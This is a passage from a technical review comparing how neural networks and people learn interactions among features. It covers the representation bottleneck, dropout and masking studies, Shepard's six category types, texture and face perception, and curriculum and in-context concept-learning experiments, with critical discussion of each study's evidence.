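The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly. For Tiny-ImageNet, the researchers used 50 of the 200 classes.

| Network | CIFAR-10: AlexNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | Tiny-ImageNet: AlexNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 88.52 | 90.50 | 90.61 | 56.00 | 56.16 | 52.56 |
| Low-order | 86.97 | 89.99 | 89.74 | 58.68 | 55.60 | 55.04 |
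| Middle-order | 86.65 | 90.29 | 90.03 | 53.88 | 55.84 | 53.36 |
| High-order | 88.68 | 90.84 | 90.79 | 56.12 | 55.36 | 53.28 |

Deng and colleagues describe the differences as within one percentage point, but on Tiny-ImageNet the low-order AlexNet scored 4.8 points higher than the middle-order one. Even so, no kind of network is consistently much better or worse. **Networks can learn strong middle-order interactions and still classify about as well as usual, so the bottleneck is a tendency of ordinary training and not a limit on what networks can represent.**

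It is less certain that middle orders are enough on their own. The middle-order recipe strengthens them but doesn't suppress low and high orders, which these networks may still depend on.

It is also unclear what the encouraging loss changes inside the network. The loss sums signed interactions, so it favors interactions that have the same sign in different contexts. J^(m) could therefore rise merely because existing middle-order interactions stopped cancelling. Taking absolute values before averaging, as suggested earlier, would show whether the interactions had become stronger.

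### Fitting and generalisation

In 2025, Deng and colleagues also compared the networks' losses on training and test images. The table shows their results for AlexNet. Ranking the VGG-16 networks by the gap between the two losses gives the same order.

| Network | CIFAR-10: training loss | Train–test gap | Tiny-ImageNet: training loss | Train–test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order | 0.093 | 0.384 | 0.188 | 1.66 |
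| Normal | 0.004 | 0.580 | 0.016 | 2.76 |
| High-order | 0.004 | 0.761 | 0.027 | 2.88 |

They conclude that low-order networks fit the training data less well but generalise better. This is true if generalising better means having a smaller gap between training and test performance. But the low-order AlexNet classified CIFAR-10 test images less accurately than the normal one (86.97% against 88.52%), although its test loss was lower (about 0.48 against 0.58). Confident mistakes add heavily to the loss, so a less confident network can make more mistakes and still have a lower loss.

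The 2025 paper summarises its results in a table that rates low-, middle- and high-order networks on structure, fitting, generalisation and robustness. Middle-order networks get "medium" on all four. The data are less clear-cut than the table. The loss figures for images don't include a middle-order network, and high-order networks fitted the training images no better than normal ones, and slightly worse on Tiny-ImageNet.

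### Resistance to attacks

An adversarial attack makes small changes to an input to cause a wrong answer. Deng and colleagues attacked networks trained on the two tabular datasets, changing the column values in up to 100 small steps. The table gives the percentage of attacked rows that each network still classified correctly.

| Network | Census, 5 layers | Census, 8 layers | Commercials, 5 layers | Commercials, 8 layers |
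|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order | 42.40 | 44.65 | 29.76 | 28.86 |
| Normal | 38.22 | 39.33 | 27.01 | 25.92 |
| Middle-order | 15.93 | 18.10 | 23.70 | 22.55 |
| High-order | 7.31 | 2.02 | 22.00 | 20.58 |

The ranking is the same in all four columns, and the differences are large on the census data. The ranking fits another of their findings, that attacks on images mainly change high-order interactions.

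But on the census data, the middle-order networks are much closer to the high-order ones than to normal ones. High orders alone don't easily explain this, because normal networks have strong high-order interactions on tabular data but resist attacks far better than the middle-order networks.

The networks' training also differed in more than the targeted order. In these tests, training for the low- and high-order networks used one loss to encourage a range of orders and another to suppress a different range, while training for the middle-order networks used only the encouraging loss. The added losses had a weight of 10 for the low- and middle-order networks but 1 for the high-order ones. Deng and colleagues caution that order doesn't fully determine robustness, since training on attacked examples also makes a network's interactions more robust.

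### Random and surrounding masks

Deng and colleagues tested whether high-order networks rely more on the overall structure of an object by masking test images in two ways. They either masked random patches, which breaks up the object, or masked the edges of the image and left the centre whole. They measured how much a network depends on structure by the area between the accuracy curves for the two kinds of masking.

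The area was largest for high-order networks and smallest for low-order ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, low-order networks even did better with random masks. The researchers suggest this is because scattered patches show more varied detail than neighbouring ones. High-order networks also had a larger area than normal ones when the visible block was in a random position instead of the centre, so the result doesn't depend on objects usually being in the middle.

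However, the networks had already been trained with random masks. The suppressing loss trained the high-order networks to find no evidence for any class in a random half of the patches, so they were bound to do badly on such images. This loss hardly affected their response to a single large block, because random sampling almost never produces one. The low-order networks had learned to keep 70% of their lead with a random 70% of the patches visible. This training could therefore produce the same ranking even if none of the networks had learned anything about the structure of objects.

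The attack results are less open to this objection, because the attacks don't mask anything.

### Masked training without an interaction loss

Training on masked images can change the interaction curve by itself. In *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied a common form of pre-training in which a network learns to fill in hidden patches of an image, often 60% or 70% of the total. They then trained the networks to classify images from 100 ImageNet classes and measured J^(m).

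Pre-training strengthened interactions of order about 0.05n to 0.5n in a vision transformer, and of order 0.1n to 0.55n in a ResNet-50. It also made both networks more accurate on test images with random patches missing. Ordinary training with parts of the images cut out or replaced also improved accuracy on these test images, but by less.

The researchers conclude that filling in hidden patches teaches a network middle-order interactions, because about a third of the image is visible while it learns. But the curve may have changed partly because the network had adapted to masked patches. The researchers filled the hidden patches with average colour when pre-training the ResNet-50, and measuring J^(m) involves nearly the same filling. Measuring the curve again with a different filling would help to separate the two explanations.

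### Dropout

Dropout, a much older technique, also hides part of the network's information. At each training step, it switches off a random share p of the inputs or internal units. An effect that needs k inputs together survives only if all k stay on, which happens with probability (1 − p)^k.

Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, prove that randomly dropping each input with probability p multiplies a product of k features by (1 − p)^k on average, and slows the learning of k-way effects by the same factor. When p is 0.5, a single feature keeps half its effect and a product of four keeps about 6%. Order here means the number of features in an interaction, and an effect counts as k-way only if no smaller set of features can explain it.

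This shrinkage only slows the growth in the number of possible combinations, although they argue that it cancels that growth. With 25 features, there are 25 single effects and 2,300 possible three-way effects. Multiplying these counts by their survival rates at p = 0.5 gives 12.5 and about 288.

The researchers trained networks on 25 random features and a random target, so any effect a network learned was spurious. More dropout made these effects smaller and reduced the share of high-order ones. In networks four times as wide, dropping internal units did little, while dropping inputs worked as well as before. Weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, reduced high-order effects only modestly. Stronger weight decay made the networks give the same output for every input.

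Dropout should therefore do harm when the data contain real high-order effects. In New York bike-hire data, where the hour and the day interact, the best dropout rate was zero. Another test added k extra features and an artificial class to a set of news texts. The artificial class was the correct label only when all k features were high. Lengerich and colleagues report that the best dropout rate fell as k rose from 1 to 3, but for k = 2 and k = 3, the accuracies at neighbouring rates differ by no more than they vary between runs.

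*Game-Theoretic Gradient Control for Robust Neural Network Training* (2025) similarly argues that dropout favours features that are useful on their own and prevents fragile combinations of neurons that fit only the training data.

*Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View* measured pair interactions between internal units and found that dropout weakened them in AlexNet and three VGG networks. The paper then tested a direct penalty on pair interactions, averaged over all context sizes. The networks trained on only a tenth of the usual images, to make overfitting more likely.

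| Test accuracy (%) | Neither | Dropout | Best penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 66.2 | 67.5 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet | 33.4 | 36.8 | 42.8 | 40.8 |

The "best" penalty is whichever of several gave the highest test accuracy, which somewhat exaggerates the benefit. Still, weakening interactions clearly helped when training images were scarce. With the full CIFAR-10 training set, the low-order networks of Deng and colleagues were slightly less accurate than normal ones, so the benefit may depend on how much training data a network has.

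### Designing a network for middle orders

Li and colleagues tested which parts of MogaNet, their network with stronger middle-order interactions, matter most by adding or removing parts and measuring the interaction curve and ImageNet accuracy.

A plain version of the network scored 82.2%. Adding the module with parallel filters and gates strengthened middle-order interactions, and then adding the module that mixes channels strengthened them further. The complete network scored 83.4%. Removing only the parallel filters, which are meant to capture several orders at once, lowered the score by just 0.3 points.

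The complete network also did better than ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network of similar size, which scored 82.1%. It found objects in photographs more accurately, with an average precision of 46.7 against 44.2. The largest MogaNet matched the largest ConvNeXt, at 87.8%, with about half as many parameters.

Li and colleagues cite the original bottleneck paper as evidence that middle orders are better for telling classes apart. That paper's results don't support this, because the middle-order networks were less accurate than normal ones in five of six comparisons. Researchers could test whether middle orders explain MogaNet's accuracy by weakening them through training, without changing the network's design, and checking whether accuracy falls.

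## Experiments on how many features people combine

Psychologists can choose the rule a person has to learn, so they know its order exactly. Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins (1961) ran the classic experiment of this kind, published as *Learning and Memorization of Classifications*.

### Six ways to divide eight objects

Participants learn by trial and error to sort eight objects into two categories, A and B, with four objects in each. The objects differ in shape (square or triangle), colour (black or white) and size (large or small). There are 70 ways to divide them, but these reduce to six types if we ignore which feature plays which role.

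The table shows each type as a product expansion. Features are coded +1 or −1, and a result of +1 means category A. The last column gives the average order of the products, which equals the average sensitivity described earlier.

| Type | Rule | Product expansion | Average order |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Feature 1 decides | x₁ | 1 |
| II | Features 1 and 2 match (exclusive-or with the labels swapped) | x₁x₂ | 2 |
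| III | Feature 3 determines whether feature 1 or feature 2 decides | (x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2 | 1.5 |
| IV | The majority of the three features decides | (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2 | 1.5 |
| V | Feature 1 decides, but the answer is reversed when features 2 and 3 are both +1 | (x₁ − x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2 | 2 |
| VI | Parity of all three features | x₁x₂x₃ | 3 |

Types II and IV are the most informative pair to compare. Type IV has a third-order term, but a person can solve it by adding the features and checking whether the total is positive. Type II has only a second-order term, but no additive score can solve it. Someone who prefers adding features to combining them should therefore find type IV easier.

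Shepard and his colleagues found the opposite, though they tested only six people. The participants made the fewest errors on type I, more on type II, still more on types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and the most on type VI.

Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues (1994), in *Comparing modes of rule-based classification learning*, repeated the experiment with 120 students. Each student learned two of the six types, so each type had 40 learners. The objects appeared one at a time, and after each answer the computer showed the student whether it was right. Training stopped after four consecutive error-free runs of eight objects, or after 400 trials.

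| Type | Average errors (%) | Average trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1.0 | 44 |
| II | 3.2 | 85 |
| III | 6.1 | 122 |
| IV | 6.5 | 127 |
| V | 7.5 | 134 |
| VI | 14.3 | over 190 |

The error rates look low because they cover all 400 possible trials and count a student as making no errors after reaching the criterion. The differences among types III, IV and V were not statistically significant.

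Order correctly predicts that type I, which is purely first-order, would be the easiest and that type VI, which is purely third-order, would be the hardest. But type II produced half as many errors as type IV, despite having a higher average order.

The number of features a person needs to look at fits these results better. Type I needs one, type II needs two, and the others need all three. Of those, type VI has by far the highest average order and was the hardest. Shepard and his colleagues suggested that people learn to ignore the third feature in type II but have to spread their attention over all three in types III to V.

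### When people can't separate the features

If selective attention explains why type II is easy, the advantage should disappear when people can't easily attend to one feature at a time. Nosofsky and Palmeri (1996) tested this in *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli* with eight colour patches that differed in hue, brightness and saturation. People tend to see a colour as a whole and have trouble judging, for example, its brightness separately from its saturation.

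Forty-eight students were assigned to each type. The types, from fewest errors to most, were I, IV, III, V, II and VI. Types III and IV were significantly easier than type II, but the difference between types V and II was not significant.

This ranking agrees with average order, which is 1 for type I, 1.5 for III and IV, 2 for II and V, and 3 for VI. It also fits the leap, the measure from learning theory described earlier. Types I, III, IV and V have a leap of 1, because each starts with a single feature and adds any others one at a time. Type II has a leap of 2 and type VI a leap of 3. Neither comparison was part of the original study, and with only six types, several measures of complexity could fit equally well.

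Nosofsky and Palmeri also fitted a model called ALCOVE, which stores every example a person has seen, classifies new ones by their similarity to the stored ones, and gradually gives more weight to the useful features. The version that best matched the colour data had an attention-learning rate of zero, so its feature weights stayed fixed, and it reproduced the whole ranking. The same model with attention learning switched on had fitted the 1994 results well.

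Hue was harder to see in the less saturated colours. This doesn't explain the result, because type II was harder than type IV whichever of the three features was irrelevant. But people learned more slowly overall than they did with shapes, so the two experiments may differ in more than how easily people could separate the features.

Children and monkeys also have trouble with type II. *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning* (Pape, Kurtz and Sayama, 2014) reviews a study in which four rhesus monkeys found it harder than types III to V, and another in which children aged three, five and eight found it the hardest of types I to IV. The paper calls the ranking from the colour experiment the "general order" and the classic ranking "paradigm-specific". The word "general" is somewhat too strong, since the animal and child studies mainly support the late position of type II and provide little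 evidence about the order of III, IV and V.

### Instructions and words

Even adults looking at simple shapes don't always find type II easier than types III to V. Kenneth Kurtz and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and ran new ones for *Human Learning of Elemental Category Structures* (2013). According to Pape and colleagues, they found that type II was no easier unless the instructions encouraged people to look for rules or attend to particular features.

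Learners of type II also fell into two groups, one fast and one slow. The average learning curve for type II may therefore describe few people, and the type's position in the ranking depends on how many fast learners are in the sample. Pape and colleagues suggest that the fast learners look for rules about two features at once.

An online replication is consistent with this result. *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* recruited participants through Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first attempt, with 38 people per type, error rates on type II were close to those on types III to V, and many people never learned the harder types. Paying participants more made no significant difference to error rates.

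Some participants had believed the rule changed during the task. The researchers therefore ran types I, II, IV and VI again, with 50 people each, and made everyone answer questions about the instructions before starting. Learning improved, but types II and IV still had similar error curves. Type II kept a small advantage in the share of learners who reached the criterion (73.1%, compared with 56.4% for type IV).

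The choice of objects matters too. Morgan and Johansen (2020), in *Comparing methods of category learning*, used pictures of rocket ships that differed in wing width, stripe length and booster size. Even after 320 trials, their students did much worse on types II, V and VI than the students in 1994. Morgan and Johansen argue that rules about the classic shapes are unusually easy to put into a few words, such as "black squares and white triangles".

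They also cite ten papers that replicated or evaluated the classic ranking, and several that did not clearly separate some of the types. They consider only the two ends of the ranking fairly reliable, with type I easiest and type VI hardest.

People can learn a pure second-order rule (type II) faster than an additive one (type IV), but mainly when they are looking for a rule and the features are easy to name. The older claim that adults generally find type II easier is too strong.

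### The shortest formula

In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), Jacob Feldman proposed a single measure of how hard any such category is to learn, which is the length of its shortest logical description. The description may use "and", "or" and "not", and its length is the number of times it mentions a feature. The shortest description of type II, "black and square, or white and triangular", mentions features four times, so its length is 4.

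For the six types, he gave lengths of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which match the classic ranking exactly. He then tested 41 types of category with three or four features. Participants saw drawings of imaginary amoebas together on one screen, with members of a species above a line and non-members below it. After a fixed time, they sorted the amoebas from memory.

Accuracy fell as the formulas got longer. People also did better when the smaller group was labelled as the species. Together these two factors explained about half of the variation in average accuracy across categories.

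The second factor offers a new explanation for the old finding that people learn "and" more easily than "or". Both have length 2, but with two features, "and" picks out one object in four and "or" picks out three. On Feldman's account, "and" is easier only because its members are the smaller group.

Finding the shortest formula is difficult, and Feldman's shortcuts sometimes missed it. Type III, for example, can be written as "not a and not c, or not b and c", which mentions four features instead of six, and type IV can be written with five. The corrected lengths for types I to VI are 1, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 10. They still rise with difficulty overall, but they imply that type III is as easy as type II, which contradicts the classic result. Other researchers later published a revised catalogue of the formulas and evidence that people use rules that aren't the shortest.

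The lengths also depend on which connecting words are allowed. If "exclusive-or" were allowed alongside "and" and "or", type VI would need only three mentions, fewer than type IV. The measure is therefore built on the assumption that people find exclusive-or complicated, and it can't explain why they do.

A more basic limitation is that a category's difficulty changes when the objects change from shapes to colours or when the instructions change, even though its shortest formula stays the same.

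Pape and colleagues propose a measure that can handle the change from shapes to colours. It adds up the uncertainty about the category that remains after a person learns the values of no features, one feature, two features and all three. One version uses the most informative features at each step, and the other averages over all choices of features. In type II, one pair of features determines the category, but the other two pairs give no information about it.

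| Type | Length in Feldman's paper | Corrected length | Uncertainty, best features | Uncertainty, average features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| II | 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| III | 6 | 4 | 2.31 | 2.37 |
| IV | 6 | 5 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| V | 6 | 6 | 2.31 | 2.60 |
| VI | 10 | 10 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The best-features version gives the classic ranking, and the average version gives the ranking for colours. This is consistent with the attention explanation, since a person who can single out features can choose the best ones. The fits are good (R² is 0.83 for the shapes and 0.97 for the colours), but each uses six data points, and the rankings were known before the measure was designed.

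### Regularities graded by order

Feldman's second account is closer to the idea of interaction order. In *An algebra of human concept learning* (2006), he describes a category by the regularities its members obey and grades each by the number of features it involves. Aitkin and Feldman (2006) explain the method in *Subjective Complexity of Categories Defined over Three-Valued Features*. "All of them are llamas" involves one feature, and "If it is red, it isn't square" involves two. Every category can be written as a list of such statements, and its complexity is the total number of features they mention. A category is simple if it can be described mostly by one- and two-feature statements, and complex if it needs many statements about all the features.

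These orders differ from those in the product expansion. In type IV, call the less common value of each feature in category A "on". No member of A has more than one feature on, so three statements, one about each pair of features, describe the category completely. But its product expansion has a third-order term and no second-order ones. By this counting rule, type II scores 4 (two statements about two features), type IV scores 6 (three statements about two features) and type VI scores 12 (four statements about three features). The second account therefore also predicts that type II is easier than type IV, and it has the same difficulty with the colour results.

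Its main advantage is that it works for features with more than two values. Aitkin and Feldman tested it on nine objects, made from three shapes and three colours, with 14 students who each learned 54 categories. Accuracy fell as complexity rose, but complexity explained only 6% of the variation for categories of three objects and 11% for categories of four.

These figures aren't comparable to the 50% from 2000, which looks far better. The earlier analysis used accuracy averaged over many people, while this one used each student's own score, which contains much more random variation. The effect was statistically significant, but the figures don't justify the paper's description of it as "a good account" of learning.

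In a third approach, Goodman, Tenenbaum, Feldman and colleagues (2008) model a learner who considers many possible rules and favours those that are short and fit the examples. According to *A rational analysis of rule-based concept learning*, the model agrees well with people's judgments in several well-known experiments and in new ones on objects with seven features. This learner can give some credence to several rules at once, so its answers don't depend only on the shortest.

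### Interactions in graphs

These category experiments don't show how many features a person can combine at once, because someone who fails to find a rule for eight objects can memorise them instead. Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) looked for the limit more directly in *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* by asking 30 academics and graduate students to interpret interactions shown in bar graphs, a kind of data they were used to reading.

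In each problem, participants saw a bar graph and had to complete a partial description of it. In a two-way problem, they might have to say whether people's preference for fresh over frozen cakes is stronger for chocolate cake or for carrot cake. In a three-way problem, they had to say how the difference between those preferences changes with another variable, such as whether the cakes are iced. Each further variable adds another level of comparison and, if every variable has two values, doubles the number of bars to compare, from four in a two-way interaction to 32 in a five-way interaction.

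Participants solved the two- and three-way problems fairly well. They were significantly less accurate, slower and less confident on four-way problems than on three-way ones. On five-way problems, they did no better than chance, and some reported losing track of the information. Halford and colleagues concluded that people can process relations among at most about four variables at a time.

The number of bars doubles with each added variable, so participants may have been limited by how many bars they could remember instead of how many variables they could combine. Halford and colleagues tried to prevent people from splitting the problems into easier parts, but a different display or more practice might still extend the limit. Four is a reasonable estimate for this kind of task, but 30 people are too few to establish it as a fixed limit on human thought.

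The limit also applies only to variables that a person has to consider together. A person can work out the parity of thirty digits by going through them one at a time and keeping track of whether the total so far is odd or even, much as transformers do when they generate intermediate results.

### Textures

Seeing doesn't have the same limit as deliberate reasoning. Experiments on visual textures show this most clearly, because experimenters can control every statistic of the image.

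In the 1960s, the vision scientist Béla Julesz studied textures made of grids of black and white squares, or checks. He proposed that people can't tell two textures apart at a glance if they have the same first- and second-order statistics, meaning the same share of white checks and the same relations between every pair of checks.

Julesz, Gilbert and Victor refuted this in *Visual Discrimination of Textures with Identical Third-Order Statistics* (1978). In one counterexample, known as the even texture, the checks in the top row and left column are coloured black or white at random, and the rest are filled in so that every two-by-two block contains an even number of white checks. Any three checks in this texture are as random as three coin flips, but any three checks in a block determine the fourth. People can easily tell the texture from a random grid.

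This result has an exact consequence for interaction order. Code the checks as +1 and −1 and write a person's probability of answering "even" as a product expansion. Any product of one, two or three different checks averages zero in both textures, so a response made only of such products would be the same for both on average. **A person who can tell the two textures apart must therefore be responding to products of at least four checks.**

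The brain need not multiply four checks together to tell the two textures apart. Every column of an even texture is either the same as the first column or its exact opposite, so the texture is full of long straight edges and rectangles. A visual system that detects edges and then compares their strengths would respond differently to the two textures. Like the "and" of several features discussed earlier, this is a simple operation that yields products of many orders.

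Victor and Conte (2012), in *Local Image Statistics*, measured how strong each kind of statistic has to be before people notice it. They flashed a grid in which one strip had a different texture from the rest, and asked people which of four positions the strip was in. They varied the strength of each statistic from zero upwards.

People were most sensitive to the overall share of white checks, then to relations between pairs, then to four-point statistics, and least sensitive to three-point statistics. These measurements come from small numbers of practised observers and cover only two-by-two blocks of checks, so they don't show what happens for combinations of ten or twenty.

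Hermundstad and colleagues (2014) offer an explanation in *Variance Predicts Salience in Central Sensory Processing*. They measured the same statistics in patches of natural photographs. People were most sensitive to the statistics that varied most from patch to patch, and the four-point statistic varied more than the three-point ones. On this account, human vision is tuned to the combinations that carry the most information in ordinary scenes, whatever their order.

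In these experiments, "order" means the number of points in an image statistic. The representation bottleneck concerns the number of other patches in view, so the dip at order three is not a human version of it.

### Faces

Faces are the standard example of configural processing, perception that depends on how parts are arranged as well as which parts are present. Much of the evidence comes from a method that Young, Hellawell and Hay introduced in *Configurational Information in Face Perception* (1987). They joined the top half of one famous face to the bottom half of another. People were slower to name the person in the top half when the halves lined up than when one was shifted sideways. Aligned halves seem to fuse into a new face, which makes the original harder to recognise. The delay disappeared when the faces were upside down.

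Later studies usually show people two composite faces and ask them to ignore the bottom halves and judge whether the top halves are the same. In a common version, the bottom halves are always different. This is a flaw because anything that makes people more willing to answer "same" can look like a change in how they see faces.

A better-controlled version, called the complete design, uses all four combinations of same and different top and bottom halves. The bottom halves are consistent with the correct answer in some trials and with the wrong answer in others. If people could ignore the bottom halves, they would be equally accurate in both cases. Researchers measure the difference in accuracy and whether it shrinks when the halves are misaligned. They can also separate accuracy from a general preference for one answer, because "same" and "different" are each correct in some trials of every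 condition.

*A Meta-Analysis and Review of Holistic Face Processing* (Richler and Gauthier, 2014) pooled the published results. The effect was nearly three times as large in the complete design as in the older one, and the effect sizes in the two designs weren't correlated. Gauthier helped develop the complete design, so this isn't a neutral comparison, but the argument about response preferences still holds.

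The composite effect is good evidence that people don't judge the two halves of a face independently, but it reveals much less about the order of the interaction. The experimenter varies only two parts, so the result can't show whether a person is combining two features, such as the eyes and the mouth, or twenty. The effect may also occur because people find it hard to attend to one part alone, as with hue and brightness in the colour experiment. To measure the order, researchers would need to vary many parts of a face independently and record people's answers to each combination, as they do when they mask parts of an image for a network.

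## People and networks tested on the same tasks

The category experiments tested only people, and the masking experiments tested only networks. Comparing people and networks directly requires both to learn the same task from the same examples. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* with type V of the six category types, in which one feature gives the right answer for six of the eight objects and the wrong answer for the other two.

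### A rule with two exceptions

In the experiment, 207 people sorted cartoon insects into good bugs and bad bugs. The eight bugs differed in their wings, body pattern and antennae. Each person completed 240 trials in five blocks of 48 and learned after every answer whether it was right. In a final test, they saw each bug twice without feedback.

Everyone saw the same number of exceptions, but at different times. In the simple-to-complex group, the first block had no exceptions, and their share rose to half by the last block. The complex-to-simple group saw the same blocks in reverse order. The third group had no curriculum, so a quarter of the bugs in every block were exceptions.

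For each person and block, the researchers identified which of ten strategies best fitted the answers, allowing for occasional slips. Without a curriculum, 30 people (47.6%) were following the one-feature rule alone by the third block and 16 (25.4%) had found the full solution, a difference that falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). People's answers on the exceptions are better evidence. In the first block, they got the exceptions right only 44% of the time, significantly worse than guessing, as you would expect if many of them were applying the one-feature rule to every bug.

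This suggests a real preference for low orders, because people seem to start with the one-feature rule even though three other simple rules also work for six of the eight objects. Those rules sort the objects by whether features 1 and 2 differ, by whether features 1 and 3 differ, or by the parity of all three features. They do as well as the one-feature rule because the four terms in the product expansion of type V have equal weight. A learner using any of these three rules would get both exceptions to the one-feature rule right but make mistakes on two other objects.

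### Networks given the same bugs in the same order

Rubruck and colleagues then trained 207 small networks, each on the exact sequence of bugs that one person had seen. The table shows the percentage of people and networks using each strategy in the final test.

| Curriculum | People: full solution | People: rule only | Networks: full solution | Networks: rule only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-to-complex | 65.3 | 22.2 | 51.4 | 19.4 |
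| None | 44.4 | 30.2 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| Complex-to-simple | 19.4 | 56.9 | 29.2 | 58.3 |

The curricula have the same ranking for people and networks, but they matter about twice as much for people. The best and worst curricula differ by 46 percentage points for people and 22 for networks. (The test had only 16 questions, so the strategy assigned to any one learner is uncertain.)

Networks without a curriculum also learned the rule first. Their accuracy on ordinary bugs typically passed 60% after 48 trials, but their accuracy on exceptions took 144 trials to reach that level. In all 63 of these networks, accuracy on exceptions fell below chance early in training.

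The simple-to-complex curriculum made both people and networks more accurate on the exceptions, but on the ordinary bugs it made people more accurate and networks slightly less accurate. The networks' loss came from the last block, in which half the bugs were exceptions. When the researchers retrained the networks with one more block that was the same for every group, the loss disappeared and the gain on exceptions shrank from 6.3 to 4.0 percentage points. People had no such extra block, so some of their gain may also come from having just seen many exceptions.

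### How much the match proves

These networks are far simpler than the image and language models discussed so far. Each has two layers, with three inputs, 32 hidden units and one output. The researchers added random noise to the hidden units and replaced 30% of the networks' answers with coin flips, to imitate human lapses.

They also chose the networks' settings to fit people, trying 35 combinations of noise level and learning rate (how far the weights move at each step) and keeping the one whose learning curves came closest to the human curves across all three curricula. So it isn't surprising that the networks' accuracy resembles people's. The strategies aren't independent evidence either, since they come from the same kind of answers.

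The share of people using a strategy differed by an average of 9.1 percentage points from the share of networks using it when both had the same curriculum. When the researchers randomly shuffled the networks across curricula, the average difference was 12.0 points. Matching the curriculum therefore brought the networks reliably closer to people, but only by 2.9 points.

Some of the results don't depend on the fitting. The simple-to-complex curriculum helped networks learn the exceptions in 34 of the 35 combinations. But all 35 started from very small weights, which is known to make networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first. So the experiment shows that a simple network can learn in much the same order as people, but it doesn't show that networks in general do.

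### Practice with a simpler or more complex rule

A second experiment is a fairer test, because the researchers kept the first experiment's network settings and refitted only the rate of random answers. They proposed that learners who have found a one-feature rule stop using the other features, and then have trouble noticing that those features matter. If so, introducing the exceptions gradually should help most when a learner has got used to relying on one feature.

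In a test of this, 1,027 people first learned to sort a different set of bugs, either by a one-feature rule or by an exclusive-or of two features. They then learned type V, with or without the simple-to-complex curriculum. The table shows the percentage who used the full solution in the last block of training.

| First task | No curriculum | Simple-to-complex |
|---|---|---|
| One-feature rule | 41.7 | 78.8 |
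| Exclusive-or | 51.4 | 73.4 |

As predicted, the curriculum helped people more after the one-feature rule than after exclusive-or. The networks showed the same pattern. At test, the curriculum raised their accuracy on exceptions by 5.1 percentage points after the one-feature rule and 1.8 after exclusive-or.

The researchers could look for the cause in the networks by estimating how many independent directions the hidden units used to tell the eight bugs apart. The estimate was 1.1 after the one-feature rule and 2.9 after exclusive-or, so practice with a first-order rule had left the hidden layer with almost no information about the other two features. They then repeated the experiment with the hidden layer frozen, so that the first task couldn't change it. This time, the curriculum helped by about 11 points after either task. This is good evidence that the first task matters in these networks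 because it can cause the hidden layer to lose features that the task doesn't use.

The evidence about people is less direct. People tend to answer more slowly when a feature they are attending to has changed since the previous bug. By the end of practice with the one-feature rule, some people showed this slowing more strongly than others for the relevant feature, and they later benefited more from the curriculum.

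### Children and image networks

Even when a category depends on one feature, people and networks can differ in which features they learn easily. In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) taught made-up categories to 24 children aged five to seven and to a convolutional network. Each category depended on size, shape or pattern alone.

In one condition, the example objects were easy to compare and the researchers labelled only one of the six pairs of examples. Children scored 100% on categories defined by shape and 69% on those defined by size. The network scored 53% on shape and 91% on size. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the network, unlike the children, also received information about whether the objects in each unlabelled pair belonged to the same category.

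The study didn't directly test combinations of features, but it points to a problem for experiments that do. If a network learns an exclusive-or of size and shape more slowly than a child, it may have trouble with shape rather than with second-order rules. The bug experiment avoided this problem because its networks received each of the three features as a number.

### Language models and logical concepts

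A language model can learn a new concept from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2024) tested whether language models learn concepts with short descriptions more easily, as Feldman found for people.

In each test, the invented word "bnik" stood for a different concept. An example might state that there are 15 apples and Alice has 10, so she has "bnik" of the apples. After seeing ten examples that fitted the concept and ten that didn't, the model had to judge whether a new case fitted. Guessing would be right half the time.

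The complexity of a concept was the number of operators in its shortest description. "Less than 5" has one operator, and "between 5 and 10" has three because it joins two comparisons with "and". The researchers tested 18 concepts at each level of complexity from one to five.

All four models did worse as complexity rose. The accuracy of Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model from Google, fell from 83% to 66%. The largest model, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, fell from 90% to 74%. Across the four models, the correlation between complexity and average accuracy ranged from −0.85 to −0.96. However, each correlation was calculated from only five averages, and the one for Qwen2-72B was not quite significant.

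Wang and colleagues conclude that language models have a bias for simplicity similar to people's. They tested no people, so the comparison relies on earlier human experiments that used different concepts. Even an ideal reasoner that considers simple concepts more likely would show the decline in accuracy on complex concepts, because twenty examples of a complex concept often fit some simpler one almost as well.

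The number of operators also doesn't measure the order of an interaction. Every concept in the study depends on at most two numbers, the total and how many Alice has. "Between 5 and 10" has three operators but depends on only one of these numbers. The experiment provides evidence about description length, but it doesn't show how well language models combine three or more features.

Models have also improved a great deal since 2024. A more informative experiment would give current language models the eight objects and six types of category described earlier, for which human error rates are well known.

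### Rearranged silhouettes

In all these tasks except the one for children, the learner receives a few clearly separate features. When people recognise an animal in a picture, they have to find the useful features themselves, many of which concern how the parts are arranged.

Convolutional networks used to do badly at recognising objects by their overall shape. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* describes tests in which they classified a teapot with the surface of a golf ball by its texture, and couldn't recognise objects from their outlines. Further tests used silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly, but with the parts scrambled. The results suggested that the networks used small stretches of contour and not the overall shape.

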